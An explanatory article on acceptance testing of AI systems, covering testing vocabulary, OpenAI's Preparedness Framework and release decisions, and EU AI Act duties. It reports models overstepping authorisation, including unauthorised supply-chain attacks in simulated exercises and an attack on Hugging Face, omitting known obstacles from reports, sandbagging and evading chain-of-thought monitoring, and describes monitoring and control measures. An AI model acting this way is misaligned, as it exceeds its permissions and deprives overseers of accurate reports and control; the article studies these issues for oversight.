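# Acceptance testing of AI systems before deployment, and what follows when a system fails

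## What is acceptance testing, and what counts as failing it?

Acceptance testing determines whether an organisation may release a system or put it to use. The practice is much older than artificial intelligence (AI). Engineers check a machine, a batch of parts or a piece of software against a specification or contract before the customer takes delivery. Companies that build AI models now run such tests before release, and public bodies and firms run them on AI systems that they buy or build for a particular job. The organisation that trains or builds a system is its developer, and the organisation that puts it to use is its deployer. One organisation can be both.

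In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of a model named GPT-6.1 Astra. The company did so because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what it had done, its head of safety systems said (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). People call this failing a test, but they also use "failing" for quite different kinds of results, which call for different decisions.

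### Tests that decide, tests that find faults, tests that rank

Much of the vocabulary comes from the International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB), which runs a certification scheme for software testers. Its *Glossary of Software Testing Terms* defines acceptance criteria as the exit criteria that a system must satisfy before a user, customer or other authorised body accepts it, and acceptance testing as the formal testing on which that body bases its decision. Somebody must therefore set the required results before the test. Somebody must also have the authority to reject the system, because otherwise the test may inform people but can't determine whether the system is accepted.

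Acceptance testing comes late in a series of checks. ISTQB's *Certified Tester Foundation Level* (2024), a syllabus for beginners, describes testing single components first, then the connections between them, then the whole system and its links to other systems, and finally the system's readiness for deployment. When a project follows these stages in order, the exit criteria for one stage are often part of the entry criteria for the next. A release gate is a point between stages that a system may pass only after a review of its test results. The gate between developer and customer matters most because, as IEEE's overview *Acceptance Testing* explains, its outcome formally establishes whether the system satisfies a contract or a regulation.

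Acceptance testing, the last stage, also has a wider scope than the earlier ones. Testers distinguish verification, which checks whether a system meets its written requirements, from validation, which checks whether it meets its users' needs in the place where they will use it. Acceptance testing focuses more on validation, and ideally the intended users do it themselves. A system can meet every written requirement and still be useless to the people who ordered it. ISTQB uses the term "absence-of-defects fallacy" for the belief that meeting the requirements is enough to make a system useful.

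Most testing during development has a different purpose, which is to find faults so that programmers can remove them. A tester triggers a failure, a programmer reproduces it, traces the cause and repairs it, and the tester then checks that the repair worked (confirmation testing) and that it broke nothing else (regression testing). *Evaluating testing methods by delivered reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) contrasts this "debug testing" with "operational testing", in which testers draw inputs at random from an operational profile, the mix of inputs the system will meet in service. Someone hunting for faults deliberately picks strange and hostile inputs, so the share of them that cause trouble does not estimate how often the system will fail in ordinary use. Operational testing does provide that estimate, though it may be a slow way to find things to repair. Frankl and colleagues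 modelled both methods, assuming that every observed failure led to a repair, and found special cases in which debug testing produced the more reliable program and others in which operational testing did.

AI developers do a lot of debug testing under the name of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to make it misbehave. Red-teaming becomes an acceptance test when someone sets a criterion for passing it. For example, a sample criterion in ISTQB's *Certified Tester AI-Testing Syllabus* (2026) requires a chatbot to score at least 95% in an internal red-teaming assessment of its refusals to promote violence, self-harm or hate speech. That score would cover only the attacks the testers chose to try, so it would not measure how the chatbot performs in daily use.

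A benchmark is a standard set of tasks used to compare models, and it normally has no pass mark. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the shelved model, Willison (2026) noted in *GPT-6 Astra* that it appeared to beat Anthropic's competing model, Fable, on most of the benchmarks OpenAI reported, although Fable 5 had no published score for one of them. This comparison might help a customer choose between the two, but it doesn't show whether either model is fit for release, since both or neither may be good enough for a given job. The same tasks could serve as an acceptance test if a purchaser wrote a minimum score into the contract, because the score would then determine whether the purchaser accepted the model.

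### Why AI is harder to accept than ordinary software

In conventional engineering, people refine a system's requirements until a programmer can turn them into code, and a tester can later trace each behaviour back to a requirement. Many AI projects start from a vague goal, and the training data supply the rest. ISTQB points out that this breaks the link between requirement and implementation. For example, nobody has written down what a good answer would be to every request a chatbot might receive. The testers must therefore write part of the specification themselves when they choose the test questions and decide how to mark the answers. If nobody thought of a behaviour, there is no criterion for judging it.

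A model may also answer the same question differently each time, because its software uses random numbers to compose answers, and a slight change of wording can alter the result as well. One correct answer therefore proves little. ISTQB's remedy is to make criteria statistical or to set thresholds, such as 95% accuracy for an image recognition system. It draws on ISO/IEC 25059, an international standard for AI quality, under which evaluators define an acceptable rate of wrong outputs in advance. Such criteria reflect what the technology can do, but whoever sets them must make a hard choice about how much error to accept. A system with 95% accuracy gets one answer in twenty wrong, and the average doesn't show whether the errors are trivial or all affect the same group of people. Some requirements can stay absolute. In another of ISTQB's examples, when an autonomous drone loses its position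 and sends a distress signal, a supervisor must be able to take control within half a second of the signal.

Developers save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints. A test result applies only to the checkpoint tested, because further training produces a new one whose behaviour may have changed in unintended ways. After release, some systems keep learning from use, so their behaviour moves away from what was accepted. Others stay the same while their surroundings change, as when a model trained on last year's data is used on this year's cases. Engineers call the resulting loss of performance drift. For both reasons, ISTQB has operators regularly retest a working model against its acceptance criteria.

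Repair is also less certain, because a programmer can often trace a failure in ordinary software to particular lines of code, whereas how a model reaches its decisions is often opaque even to its developer. In the workflow that ISTQB teaches, developers train a model further or prepare the data again if it does markedly worse on fresh test data than it did during tuning. A failed test is an ordinary event in machine learning, and most models now in use will have had earlier versions that fell short. The interesting failures occur when a developer or deployer thought the system was ready.

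### The model and the system around it

Here, a model is a trained network, a very large set of numbers that are adjusted during training and together turn an input into an output. People almost always use a model as part of a system, which also includes standing instructions, tools the model can operate (such as a web browser or a program that runs code), filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring by staff or software, and rules about who may use the system and for what. Testers can examine the model alone, then run system and acceptance tests on the whole product once engineers have built the model into it.

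The same model can fail in one system and pass in another. OpenAI announced that it would open GPT-6 Astra to paying ChatGPT customers within days of its launch but would keep the model's most powerful cybersecurity capabilities for a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). If the criterion were "the system must not help strangers to break into computer networks", a version that gave every subscriber those capabilities could fail, while one that only vetted security staff can reach might pass. Similarly, a model that passed as a chat program may fail once someone connects it to a company's payment software, because its errors can then cause wrong transfers. A report that a model passed is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which tools, filters and users the test included.

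### Capability, safeguard and alignment tests

Capability tests measure what a model can do, including things its developer doesn't want it to be able to do. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, describes how Anthropic tested whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet could help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic studied how much novices benefited from access to the model, how far the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and how well it answered the questions in LAB-Bench, a public benchmark. Testers of dangerous capabilities have to draw out the model's best performance, because a weak attempt produces a low score that could make a dangerous model look safe.

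Safeguard tests check whether a system's protections hold when someone tries to get around them. They often test for jailbreaks, which are prompts or tricks that get a model to do what its developer meant it to refuse. GPT-6 Astra is more resistant to jailbreaks than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). That comparison doesn't establish whether the resistance is sufficient for a model with Astra's abilities.

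Alignment tests check whether a model does what its users and developer intend when it could do something else. Before GPT-6 Astra's public release, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) put it through simulated cybersecurity exercises and counted how often it carried out an unauthorized supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that others rely on. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that it completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. In some runs, GPT-6 Astra kept attacking after being told that anything not listed was out of bounds.

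Those percentages are evidence about the model more than about the product customers receive, because AISI ran these exercises without OpenAI's standard safeguards. AISI also warned that the model's awareness of being in a simulation could have influenced some of its behavior. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". A weaker model may also score zero because it lacks the skill to complete an attack, so part of the rise from one model to the next may reflect greater ability rather than a greater readiness to overstep.

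### Four results that people call failure

In the simplest case, a system fails acceptance testing by missing a fixed criterion. If a hospital requires 95% accuracy from a program that reads scans and the program reaches 91%, that version does not go into use. The developer may repair it and submit it again. The hospital may also conclude that 95% was the wrong figure, but then it should say so openly and give reasons that do not depend on the result, because a threshold changed to fit the score is no longer a criterion. OpenAI's remark about GPT-6.1 Astra sounds like this kind of failure, but the press accounts attach no number to "the bar", so outsiders cannot tell whether the system missed a fixed criterion or the company made a judgement on the day.

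Crossing a capability threshold is nearly the reverse of failing a test, because the model has done too well. Such a threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards. According to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026), GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to cross the company's "critical" threshold in cybersecurity, but OpenAI still released it in phases, starting with businesses so that they could deal with their vulnerabilities. When a model crosses a threshold, the developer has to decide which safeguards it now needs and whether they are strong enough in practice. The crossing is a reason to withhold the model only if they are not. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve company policies it compared.

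A new version may also turn out worse than the one before it. Engineers call this a regression, and they measure it against the older version rather than against fixed criteria. A model can therefore get worse and still meet every criterion, or improve a great deal and still miss one. Regressions often arrive together with gains. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI's testers found GPT-6.1 Astra less likely to slacken on difficult tasks but more likely to continue without permission. The decision is whether to replace the old version or leave it in service while the developers look for the cause, and it depends on whether the gain is worth the loss to the people who will bear it. The comparison is valid only if both versions took the same test. AISI's zero for GPT-5.5, for instance, came from a smaller set of runs than the figures for its successors.

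Sometimes the tests produce too little evidence to decide. If an image recognition system gets 96 pictures out of 100 right, its score beats a criterion of 95%, but by the usual statistical reckoning its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 90% to 98%. A larger sample narrows this range but never eliminates it. Only an exhaustive test can prove a program free of faults, and *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment* describes how testers get from a finite set of results to a belief about future reliability as "often arbitrary". When the evidence is inconclusive, the system needs more testing, or a use narrow enough for the existing evidence to cover. Until then it remains unaccepted, because those who want the release must show that it meets the criterion. Nobody has shown that the system is defective, though, so the written record should distinguish "not yet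 shown" from "rejected" for whoever next considers using the model.

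## What do AI developers require of a model before release?

The companies that train the most capable AI models publish safety policies that set conditions for release. METR compared these policies and found many of the same elements: tests that try to draw out a model's full abilities, a timetable for testing, conditions for halting development, oversight from inside and outside the company, and a procedure for updating the policy.

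OpenAI has applied its policy to three models that crossed the policy's thresholds. The main document is OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company calls "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. Its second version dates from April 2025. In August 2026 the company was looking to revise the framework, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, but in November it was still sorting new models into the framework's two levels, High and Critical. A companion document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains to regulators how the company meets its legal duties.

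### Three dangers, six thresholds

OpenAI tests for many faults, but its Preparedness Framework covers only severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks an ability if it could plausibly lead to such harm, tests can measure it closely, people could not do the same damage with existing tools, and the damage would be immediate or impossible to remedy. Three areas currently qualify: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research).

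OpenAI sets two capability thresholds in each area. A model at the High level makes an existing route to severe harm significantly easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before deploying it. A model at the Critical level opens an unprecedented route to severe harm and needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
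| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish once someone connects it to equipment |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automates finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or carries out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a broad goal |
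| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keeps that up for several months |

OpenAI also studies some dangers for which it has set no thresholds, such as sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms in a test. If a model sandbags, testers must either find a method that overcomes it or assume a cautious upper estimate of what the model can do. The Frontier Governance Framework is broader, since it counts a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. It also adds three tiers for loss of control over a model, most of which OpenAI describes as exploratory.

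### From a test score to a decision

OpenAI applies the procedure to every frontier model it plans to release and to any agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) that is a substantial advance, even if only staff will use it. An older model must go through the procedure again if its conditions of use change substantially, for instance if customers may now train it further. A distilled model, which is trained on the outputs of another model, usually gets lighter treatment. It ordinarily needs no additional safeguards if the original model stayed below High.

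Testers then try to get as much out of the model as an attacker could. They use its most powerful settings and the best supporting software, and they test a version that rarely refuses dangerous requests. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, because after release someone may find a better way to draw out the model's abilities. Most of this testing is automated. Each automated test has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI sets in advance as a sign that the model may have reached High or Critical.

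The scores go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body of leaders from across the company. The group may conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or it may ask for closer study by expert red-teamers, laboratory scientists or outside assessors. The framework calls for "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", which includes how far the group trusts the tests, so a score above the indicative threshold is not decisive on its own.

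If the model has crossed a threshold, staff list the ways severe harm could occur in the planned deployment. For each one, they choose safeguards, a way to measure how well these work, and a target level of effectiveness. They consider two sources of harm separately. For malicious users, OpenAI may argue that the model refuses and withstands jailbreaks, that monitors would catch misuse in time, or that only trustworthy people will have access. For a model that causes harm by itself, it may argue that the model cannot work alone, that it has sound values, that it reliably follows instructions, that its overseers would detect and stop it, or that the system gives it no means of doing damage. A tendency to overstep instructions, such as the fault reported in GPT-6.1 Astra, has no threshold of its own and is treated as a weakness in one of these arguments.

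Before 2025, OpenAI checked its safeguards by repeating the capability tests on the model with the safeguards in place. It now calls that approach flawed and assesses each safeguard separately. OpenAI records the findings and an estimate of the residual risk in a Safeguards Report, and the advisory group decides whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or propose stronger safeguards or a narrower deployment. The group also considers what other companies have already released. Under stated conditions, OpenAI may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model with weaker safeguards.

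OpenAI's advisory group only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone he designates, accepts the residual risk and decides on release, and he can do so without the group's participation. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review a decision, and the board can reverse one, but the framework does not require approval from either before release. In ordinary acceptance testing, the customer who will use the product can refuse delivery, whereas here OpenAI builds the model, sets the criteria, judges the results and accepts the risk on behalf of people outside the company.

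Publication is the main check available to those people. For major releases, OpenAI promises to disclose the scope of the tests, the results in each tracked area and its reasons for deploying, though it may redact or summarise this information. It publishes the information in a system card, a long report that accompanies a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers jailbreaks, health advice, invented facts, deception of users and obedience to restrictions, and it includes evaluations by AISI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour. The six thresholds do not cover most of those subjects.

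### Research, internal use and release

A test just before release comes too late to prevent harm that a model does inside the company. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) made this argument, noting that an agent could sabotage research or copy itself out of the company's computers while staff were training or using it. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 partly addressed this concern by requiring safeguards during development for Critical models, and safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of models with High cybersecurity abilities. Most of the procedure still concerned external release.

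In July 2026, an OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while trying to complete a task. OpenAI tightened its rules for research in response. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward, on the models it meant to deploy, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports. It also began monitoring more of the work in which models use tools. Software now inspects a model's activity as it produces each piece of text and passes suspicious cases to automated investigators. If an alert concerns a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff should pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes an extra 20% of the computing power used to run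 the monitored models.

By November OpenAI was describing its controls in three stages, with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, in the research stage it contains models in sandboxes, which are closed computing environments. In internal deployment it tests alignment and watches behaviour closely, and in external deployment it guards against misuse and misalignment at scale. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that models have no live internet connection during training. Once staff start working with a model, they may give it access to the wider internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal systems. Sandboxes alone are then not enough, so OpenAI has to rely more on the model's own conduct and on monitoring. A central system called Control Room can stop the output of a research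 job within 35 seconds of an order.

The reviews between these stages are effectively release gates, and they make internal deployment a separate decision. GPT-6.2 Astra went through such a review in autumn 2026. Before letting more of its staff use the model in Codex, its programming tool, OpenAI assessed the model's behaviour, improved the isolation of its research environments and built Control Room, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).

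OpenAI also wants to base decisions during training on safety cases, the written arguments with supporting evidence that aviation and nuclear power use. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Under a capability threshold, a model goes ahead if testers find no signs that it is dangerous. A safety case shifts the burden of proof to the developer, who has to argue that the work is safe, and a gap in the evidence counts against going ahead.

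OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" but concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aircraft, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that the September guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to internal or external deployment. Most of them describe good training practice. Developers should avoid rewarding a model for cheating, use saved checkpoints to attack their own sandboxes and find the gaps, and keep tamper-proof records of what agents did. One guideline, which resembles an acceptance criterion, says developers should track how often a model recognises a test and set "blocking thresholds" for this. IT之家 reports that by November OpenAI was asking for stronger evidence of alignment throughout training and accepted that this would slow its releases.

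A safety case needs a reviewer who is prepared to reject it. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose work is meant to complement its safety cases. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists the four claims that Apollo will examine: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. These claims are specific enough to be disproved, since a single documented attempt would refute the one about internal use. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information from them but may not remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that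 they have less access than Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September, when he pledged to let evaluators see what employees see.

### Three models released above a threshold

OpenAI strengthened its safeguards, widened its testing and brought in outside experts in June 2025, as its models approached the High level in biology. GPT-6 Astra was a harder test of this procedure because it was the first model to reach the Critical level.

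On August 7, 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra might have critical cybersecurity abilities and paused internal work on it that did not meet stricter security controls. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the finding on September 1, after further tests. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The company released it two days later. The new protections included stricter isolation, encrypted checkpoints and monitoring of the model's tool use, as Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports. OpenAI also trained the model to refuse harmful requests more reliably and kept its strongest cybersecurity functions for trusted testers. The company acknowledged that these limits also prevent some legitimate work by agencies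 and businesses that want to repair their own weaknesses, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

OpenAI also developed Astra before completing the rules for such a model. The 2025 framework gives examples of adequate safeguards only for High models. For Critical ones, it requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified a standard. The company expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level, but in mid-August it already had evidence that Astra might be Critical and had not yet made the revision. It therefore had to work out what the Critical level required while it held a model that might already have reached it, with a release in prospect. It did pause much of the work meanwhile. But people who set a requirement at that point know what the product can do and what they would lose by delaying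 it, a problem that fixing criteria before the test is supposed to avoid.

GPT-6.2 Astra and a lighter model, GPT-6.2 Sol, followed in November. Both reached Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. Infobae reports that GPT-6.2 Astra ran arbitrary code in 53.5% of attempts in a test on recently disclosed flaws in Google's Chrome browser and its V8 engine, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI tightened the default restrictions on risky requests, so the new models are less useful than their predecessor even for permitted security work.

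The new Astra was also the first model OpenAI released at the High level in AI self-improvement. Thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the tests behind this finding from the system card. They check whether the model can find out why a research experiment failed, write faster code for an OpenAI chip, shorten the training of a small language model, improve a model somebody else has trained, and build one that ranks well in a competition. Sol did not reach High. The 2025 framework lists only security controls specifically for this threshold, such as restricted access to the model. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring for misaligned behaviour, since a model that helps with research could tamper with test results or mislead the researchers who build its successors. Thezvi grants that the measures "are not nothing" but does not expect them to be enough when it matters most.

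None of the six thresholds concerns honesty, yet both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when they reported on their work. They had also become easier to jailbreak in early tests. OpenAI adjusted which requests the models refuse, but it was still investigating the omissions when it released the models. Such omissions could cause trouble in any office, and without a threshold that covered them, OpenAI had to decide how much weight to give them.

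### How other developers' criteria compare

OpenAI took parts of its procedure from competitors. According to the notes in its framework, requiring both a capabilities report and a safeguards report parallels Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and Meta's Frontier AI Framework influenced the conditions for tracking a danger. The companies therefore measure similar things. Anthropic's tests of whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet could help a novice towards a biological weapon address much the same question as OpenAI's High threshold in biology.

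Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels, or CCLs. When a model reaches one, the company holds "safety case reviews prior to external launches" to demonstrate that it has reduced the risks to manageable levels, according to a passage quoted by the agency Winsome Marketing. Google DeepMind thus uses safety cases before release, whereas OpenAI's September guidelines concern training. Both policies let whoever conducts the review decide how much risk is acceptable, since one calls for "manageable" risks and the other for risks that are "sufficiently minimized".

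Developers' scales are not interchangeable, even when their wording is similar. The Michael Dukakis Institute, which campaigns for a public registry of AI capabilities, objects that nobody outside OpenAI can say whether the company's Critical level matches another developer's. Suppose a hospital is choosing between a model that OpenAI rates High in biology and one that Google DeepMind places below its own threshold. The hospital cannot conclude that Google's model is less dangerous, because the two companies may have set their thresholds differently, and one may have been better at eliciting what its model can do.

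### Can a model fail these criteria?

Only one of OpenAI's six capability thresholds includes a measurable rate of performance. A model meets the Critical threshold for self-improvement if it can produce a new generation of model in a fifth of the time, though a "superhuman" research agent would also meet it. The other thresholds depend on words such as "meaningful", "reasonably hardened" and "many". OpenAI does set numbers in advance for its automated tests, as indicative thresholds, and for the effectiveness it wants from each safeguard. The framework does not give these numbers, and the advisory group is not bound by them. Release depends on whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI sets no figure for that.

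Some findings from November show how much a model's classification can depend on the reading of one word. In the Frontier Governance Framework, a model in the middle tier for loss of control can "reliably" evade detection, including by people or software monitoring its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. GPT-6.2 Astra evaded such monitoring better than its predecessor in some tests, but whether it did so reliably is a matter of opinion until someone specifies a rate. The Critical threshold in cybersecurity, which refers to "many hardened" systems, is just as imprecise. OpenAI had already placed Astra's predecessor at Critical, even though the new Astra left the 15 hardest challenges in one evaluation unsolved and no model managed to attack a fully protected target. Someone who read "many hardened" more strictly might have placed both models lower.

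Critics conclude that a model cannot fail criteria of this sort, because "sufficiently minimized" does not define any result that would count as failure. If the company wants to release the model, it can call the remaining risk small enough, and no outsider can point to a number that it missed. The Dukakis Institute objects that OpenAI sets the Critical threshold on its own scale and does the assessing itself. The institute also credits OpenAI with disclosing an unusual amount about Astra, including facts against the company's own interest.

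The looseness of OpenAI's release criteria has sometimes worked against its commercial interests. The company treats a model as having crossed a threshold when it cannot rule this out, even without direct evidence. It slowed work on Astra while the evidence was still preliminary, and it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra although no published figure required it to. Judgement can therefore lead OpenAI to withhold a model, but outsiders cannot work out which result would have kept GPT-6.2 Astra from release.

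Developers argue that fixed numbers go out of date. Better supporting software can raise a model's score without any change to the model, so OpenAI treats each test as a lower bound and keeps revising its tests. Models can also reach the top of the scale. Seventeen months after OpenAI published the second version of its framework, one had done so in cybersecurity, and thezvi now wonders whether there should be a higher level.

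In late 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the continuation of a text. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards whenever a model was about to pass a limit. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published figures come from its internal code, so nobody else can verify them.

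These are good reasons to revise numbers often and to rely on several of them, but weaker reasons for having no number that binds a particular release. Before testing a model, OpenAI could state which success rate for jailbreaks or which frequency of unauthorised actions would block its release, and then set different figures for the next model. It already fixes scores in advance for its own use, as the indicative thresholds show.

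Where no sensible number exists, a company can still commit to a claim that could turn out false. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI records why it considers a model's risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate that justification. If it published those conditions with each model, outsiders could check whether any had occurred.

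## What do laws and purchasers require, and what can they do after a failure?

A developer that writes its own criteria can also decide that its model has met them. A law can take that decision away from the developer, or at least penalise it for deploying a model that failed. The European Union (EU) tells developers to set thresholds and act on the results, while China publishes the pass marks itself. In the United States, federal agencies have to test the systems they use, and California and New York mainly require developers to publish their findings. Private purchasers rely on the acceptance clauses in their contracts, which determine when they may refuse delivery.

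### High-risk systems in the European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists stand-alone uses such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Annex I covers AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery. Most of the duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A company that builds a high-risk system only for its own use is also a provider.

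Providers must test a high-risk system before they sell it or anyone starts using it. According to the European Commission's *Article 9*, they must test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. A metric is what testers measure, and a probabilistic threshold limits how often something may go wrong. For example, the maker of a program that sorts job applications might measure how often it rejects qualified people and set a limit of 3%. If the program then rejects 5% of them, it has failed, and the maker can't make it pass by raising the limit to 6%. But the Act gives no figures, so the maker could have chosen 6% at the start. A regulator could still object that 6% was too lenient for a hiring tool.

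A provider may not put a system that fails on the market until the system complies with the Act. The provider confirms compliance through a formal check called a conformity assessment. For most Annex III uses the provider does this check itself, though some biometric systems need an outside body. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity. It does not have to show the failed test to any official at that stage, but a provider that markets a non-compliant system risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

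Under Article 20, a provider that has "reason to consider" that a system it has released breaks the rules must immediately repair, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. That wording also covers a provider that ignores its own test results. Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall retrieves the system from the organisations using it or takes it out of service. If the provider does nothing, the national market surveillance authority can order these measures and, if necessary, ban the system. Deployers must stop using a system and inform the provider and the authority if they have reason to believe that it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights even when they follow its instructions.

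A repaired system may need a new assessment. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", even if the modified system stays with its current customer. Article 3(23) defines this as a change after release that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Systems that keep learning in use are exempt if they change only in ways the provider specified in advance. A customer that makes a substantial modification becomes the provider and takes over the provider's duties. So a bank that buys a credit-scoring program and retrains it on its own records could become responsible for assessing the result.

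These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026 for the Annex III uses, but an amending regulation known as the AI Omnibus came into force six days earlier and moved the date to December 2, 2027, as the National Law Review reports. They will apply to AI in regulated products from August 2, 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide by AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator. Until December 2, 2027, an employer that finds its new recruitment program faulty cannot invoke Article 20 and has to rely on its contract and on older laws, such as those against discrimination.

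### General-purpose models in the European Union

The rules for general-purpose models took effect earlier, in August 2025. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable models, those "with systemic risk", to evaluate them, attack them in tests, and assess and reduce the risks they pose. It sets no pass mark and does not explicitly require a developer to withhold a model whose risks are too high.

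Independent experts drafted a code of practice that supplies much of this detail. Developers may sign it or show another way that they comply with the Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral AI among the signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list.

That chapter, which the website artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, contains a procedure for accepting or rejecting a model's risks. The developer first identifies the systemic risks. For each one, it defines tiers of danger based on what the model can do and, if the developer wishes, how it tends to behave. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. The developer then explains how it will use the tiers to judge whether each risk, and the overall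 risk, is acceptable. It also adds a safety margin in case the testers failed to draw out the model's full abilities, the model later improves, or someone gets around the safeguards.

The requirement for an unreached tier affects OpenAI because three of its models have already reached Critical, its highest level, in cybersecurity. The Code requires tiers for cyberattack risk, so OpenAI, as a signatory, needs a further cybersecurity tier in the framework it gives the EU, whatever its Preparedness Framework contains. OpenAI's current thresholds also seem too loosely worded to meet the Code's requirement that tiers be measurable.

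A developer that has signed the Code may proceed if the risks are acceptable. If they are not, or soon will not be, it must first take measures to make them acceptable. Depending on the case, it must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model, then add safeguards and repeat the whole assessment. The duty covers development and use as well as sale, so keeping a dangerous model in-house does not satisfy it. The developer does not have to abandon a failed model, and may try again with the same model and better safeguards any number of times, as long as it does a new assessment each time.

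CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers this chapter a minimum standard that goes far beyond current industry practice and could improve safety if enough companies adopt it. But the developer still decides how much risk is acceptable, and has a good deal of freedom over when to decide. Signatories must confirm the framework containing their criteria at least two weeks before releasing a model, by which time they may already have seen many of its test results. They can revise the framework later if they log what they changed and why. These rules make it harder to change a criterion secretly but do not ensure that the developer sets it before the first test.

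Some developers, including OpenAI, also reserve the right to relax their safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, has told signatories to use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. The office gave this guidance at a meeting, and a company could still argue about what counts as exceptional.

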